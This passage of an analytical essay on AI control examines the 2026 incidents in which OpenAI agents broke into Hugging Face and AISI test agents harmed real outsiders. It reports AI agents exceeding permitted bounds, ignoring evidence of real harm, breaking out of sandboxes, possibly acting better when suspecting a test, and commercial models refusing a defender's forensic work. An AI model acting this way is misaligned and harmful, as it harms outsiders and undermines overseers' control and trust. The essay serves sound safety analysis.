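A patch protects against every attacker who would have used the flaw it fixes, whichever model they have, whereas an alignment method works only on models whose developers use it. If Anthropic had spent those four and a half months finding a perfect alignment method, GLM-5.3 would have been no safer unless Z.ai had adopted it. Even then, somebody who downloaded the weights might have trained the model's good aims away.

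Progress on patching is also much easier to check than progress on alignment. A tester can reproduce a flaw, apply the fix and confirm that the flaw has gone. A lab that thinks it has aligned a model can't confirm it this way, because a scheming model would also pass the tests. Patching can also be divided among thousands of companies that don't have to agree on anything, and nobody knows how to divide alignment like that. So Project Glasswing doesn't show whether a few months are enough for alignment.

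Mythos Preview and related models found possible flaws so fast that outside firms had reviewed only about one in six. A lab that used controlled models for alignment research would probably face a similar backlog, with work that takes longer to check and that a scheming model might have sabotaged. With only a short lead, the lab could end up with a lot of research that nobody has had time to read. This is a good reason to follow Redwood's advice and give such models work that people can check easily.

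Some people thought governments were paying too much attention to the patching. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to ask what a very capable model will do when someone gives it a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect restrictions. It points out that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and its greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder tasks and more freedom, so its rare failures do more damage. Two examples of this followed within three months.

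### Two tests that affected outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. Later that month, in a hacking test at AISI, agents that mostly ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people and organisations unrelated to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the model mainly responsible for the first incident was a research model OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody outside OpenAI had its weights or could rent it. Only the organisations running the agents could have prevented either incident, even if open-weight models had been banned everywhere. The two incidents are therefore the best evidence so far that control inside labs matters before comparable weights spread. OpenAI expects that period to be short, and wrote that many other models, including open-source ones,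 would soon reach comparable abilities.

There is some evidence that better control would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had safeguards for its customers' models that it hadn't applied to this test. When it repeated the test, using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but it didn't do so in this test. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That claim is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident and so knew what to look for.

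AISI's incident was smaller, and the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents hadn't escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm. A volunteer refused the most dangerous submission from an agent, and AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

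In both tests the organisations had turned off or reduced some safeguards to see how much the models could do, so the incidents are weak evidence of how these models behave for ordinary customers. But AISI says this way of testing has been common practice, so the incidents are better evidence of what can happen inside a lab. Two incidents are too few to show how often such things happen, and any that nobody detected are missing from the record.

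Neither incident is good evidence of scheming. The agents were trying to finish a difficult task, and AISI couldn't be sure when its agents understood that they were acting on real people. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, makes ignorance a less convincing explanation. When AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the conduct severe. Control has to work on a model like this too, even if the model has no long-term plan of its own.

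### How long detection took

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first did something out of bounds on the internet | 26 May | 25 July |
| Agents first attacked outsiders in the main incident | About 10 July | 25 July |
| A security alert led to an investigation | 19 July | 28 July |
| Staff acted on the test runs | Began stopping them on 19 July | Stopped all of them within an hour of the alert |

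OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since the agents first reached the internet without permission. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intruders, and it announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

In tests by Air and colleagues, agents copied a model to a poorly defended machine within an hour, so a week would have given OpenAI's agents time to spread if they had been trying to. A week is also only slightly better than the ten days that companies typically take to detect an ordinary intruder.

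Better alarms alone would not have solved the problem, because detecting a model's misbehaviour helps only if the developer responds. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the behaviour in late May, six weeks before the break-in, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have stopped the agents. In early July the agents overloaded an internal system so badly that it failed. The security team repaired it and let the tests resume, and the leaders who handled the failure didn't know what the earlier signs meant.

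AISI's agents were active for three days before anyone noticed. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so the alarm came from general network monitoring, after which AISI acted quickly.

### What the labs made public

OpenAI reported dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model, which Dickson had doubted labs would do. Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible when it announced the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI linked the break-in to one of its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. A week later it added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

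However, OpenAI spoke publicly about the attack after its victim had, and somebody might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. May and June are a fairer test of Dickson's worry, because the agents were already breaking rules but the trouble stayed mostly inside OpenAI. The public first heard about it on 26 August, in a report that OpenAI wrote because of the break-in. If the agents had never left the company's own systems, the public might still not know.

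OpenAI was also slow to release details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and that its president avoided journalists' questions. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for full openness and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. The full report came 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. That is reasonable for a complicated investigation, but other labs would spend about a quarter of a four-month lag without knowing what to guard against.

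METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on the same day, so the public doesn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI. But most of what people know about OpenAI's security failures still comes from OpenAI itself.

In July, Anthropic also disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic later concluded that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and it gave METR at least eight weeks to review the incidents. AISI published a failure of its own, but it is a government body whose job is to find such behaviour, so its openness isn't much evidence of how open companies will be.

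American law may not add much. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the break-in as a reason. But the bill would require reports only of incidents outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. As drafted, it wouldn't have required anyone to report either of the July incidents.

### What the developers changed

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The company encrypted the research model and locked researchers out of it.

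OpenAI also now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in that stage of training or in tests. Staff who get one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is introducing safeguards earlier in development. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it is also changing its training to discourage cheating and deception.

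This is a rare look at a control tax in practice. OpenAI says the work was costly and significantly delayed its research. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead, and the paused run lost more time than that. Fortune quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for ways to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries". He may well be right, but a company that has just slowed down also has an interest in its rivals doing the same.

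AISI now requires its staff to justify giving agents internet access, and it is building monitors that can block an action during a test. It is also checking that its tasks are solvable, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

It's too early to say how well any of this works. AISI's October follow-up found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, tries to break out of its test environment less than earlier versions. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's willingness to spend money and pause, but thought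 the company still saw alignment as a practical engineering problem and wouldn't solve it that way. The changes make it more likely that someone will notice the next such incident, but they may help less against a model that hides what it is doing.

### A Chinese open-weight model in the defence

Hugging Face was already investigating the attack with open-source models on its own machines when OpenAI contacted it (OpenAI (2026)). The agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face needed a model's help to reconstruct more than 17,000 of them. It used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 because commercial models had refused. A company that has just been hacked also has good reason to keep its records off other companies' servers, because those records may contain passwords and private data.

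Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model went out of control and hacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model. Simon Willison (2026) saw the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

The investigation is a strong case against banning open weights outright. GLM 5.2 was good enough for the work despite being several months behind the best closed models, so defenders may not always need the newest weights. But this was one investigation, done after the attack was over, and it can't settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. GLM 5.2 also did well in AISI's simulated attacks.

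Labs could also help defenders by giving vetted organisations models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access after the break-in. Anthropic's October programme has three levels. The Hacker News reports that, on 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 for customers with the basic defensive level, and none for those with the level meant for authorised attack exercises. A defender with only basic access might therefore still get a refusal when the evidence looks too much like an attack. Defenders also have to apply before the emergency, which small organisations may not think to do.

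Buck Shlegeris hoped that the controlled models of careful developers would protect everyone else from uncontrolled ones. But in July the attack came from a leading lab's own model, running without its usual safeguards, and a weaker model with no lab-level control helped the victim recover. His argument could still turn out to be right, but only if labs control their best models during tests as well as in products, and people under attack can use those models when they need them.
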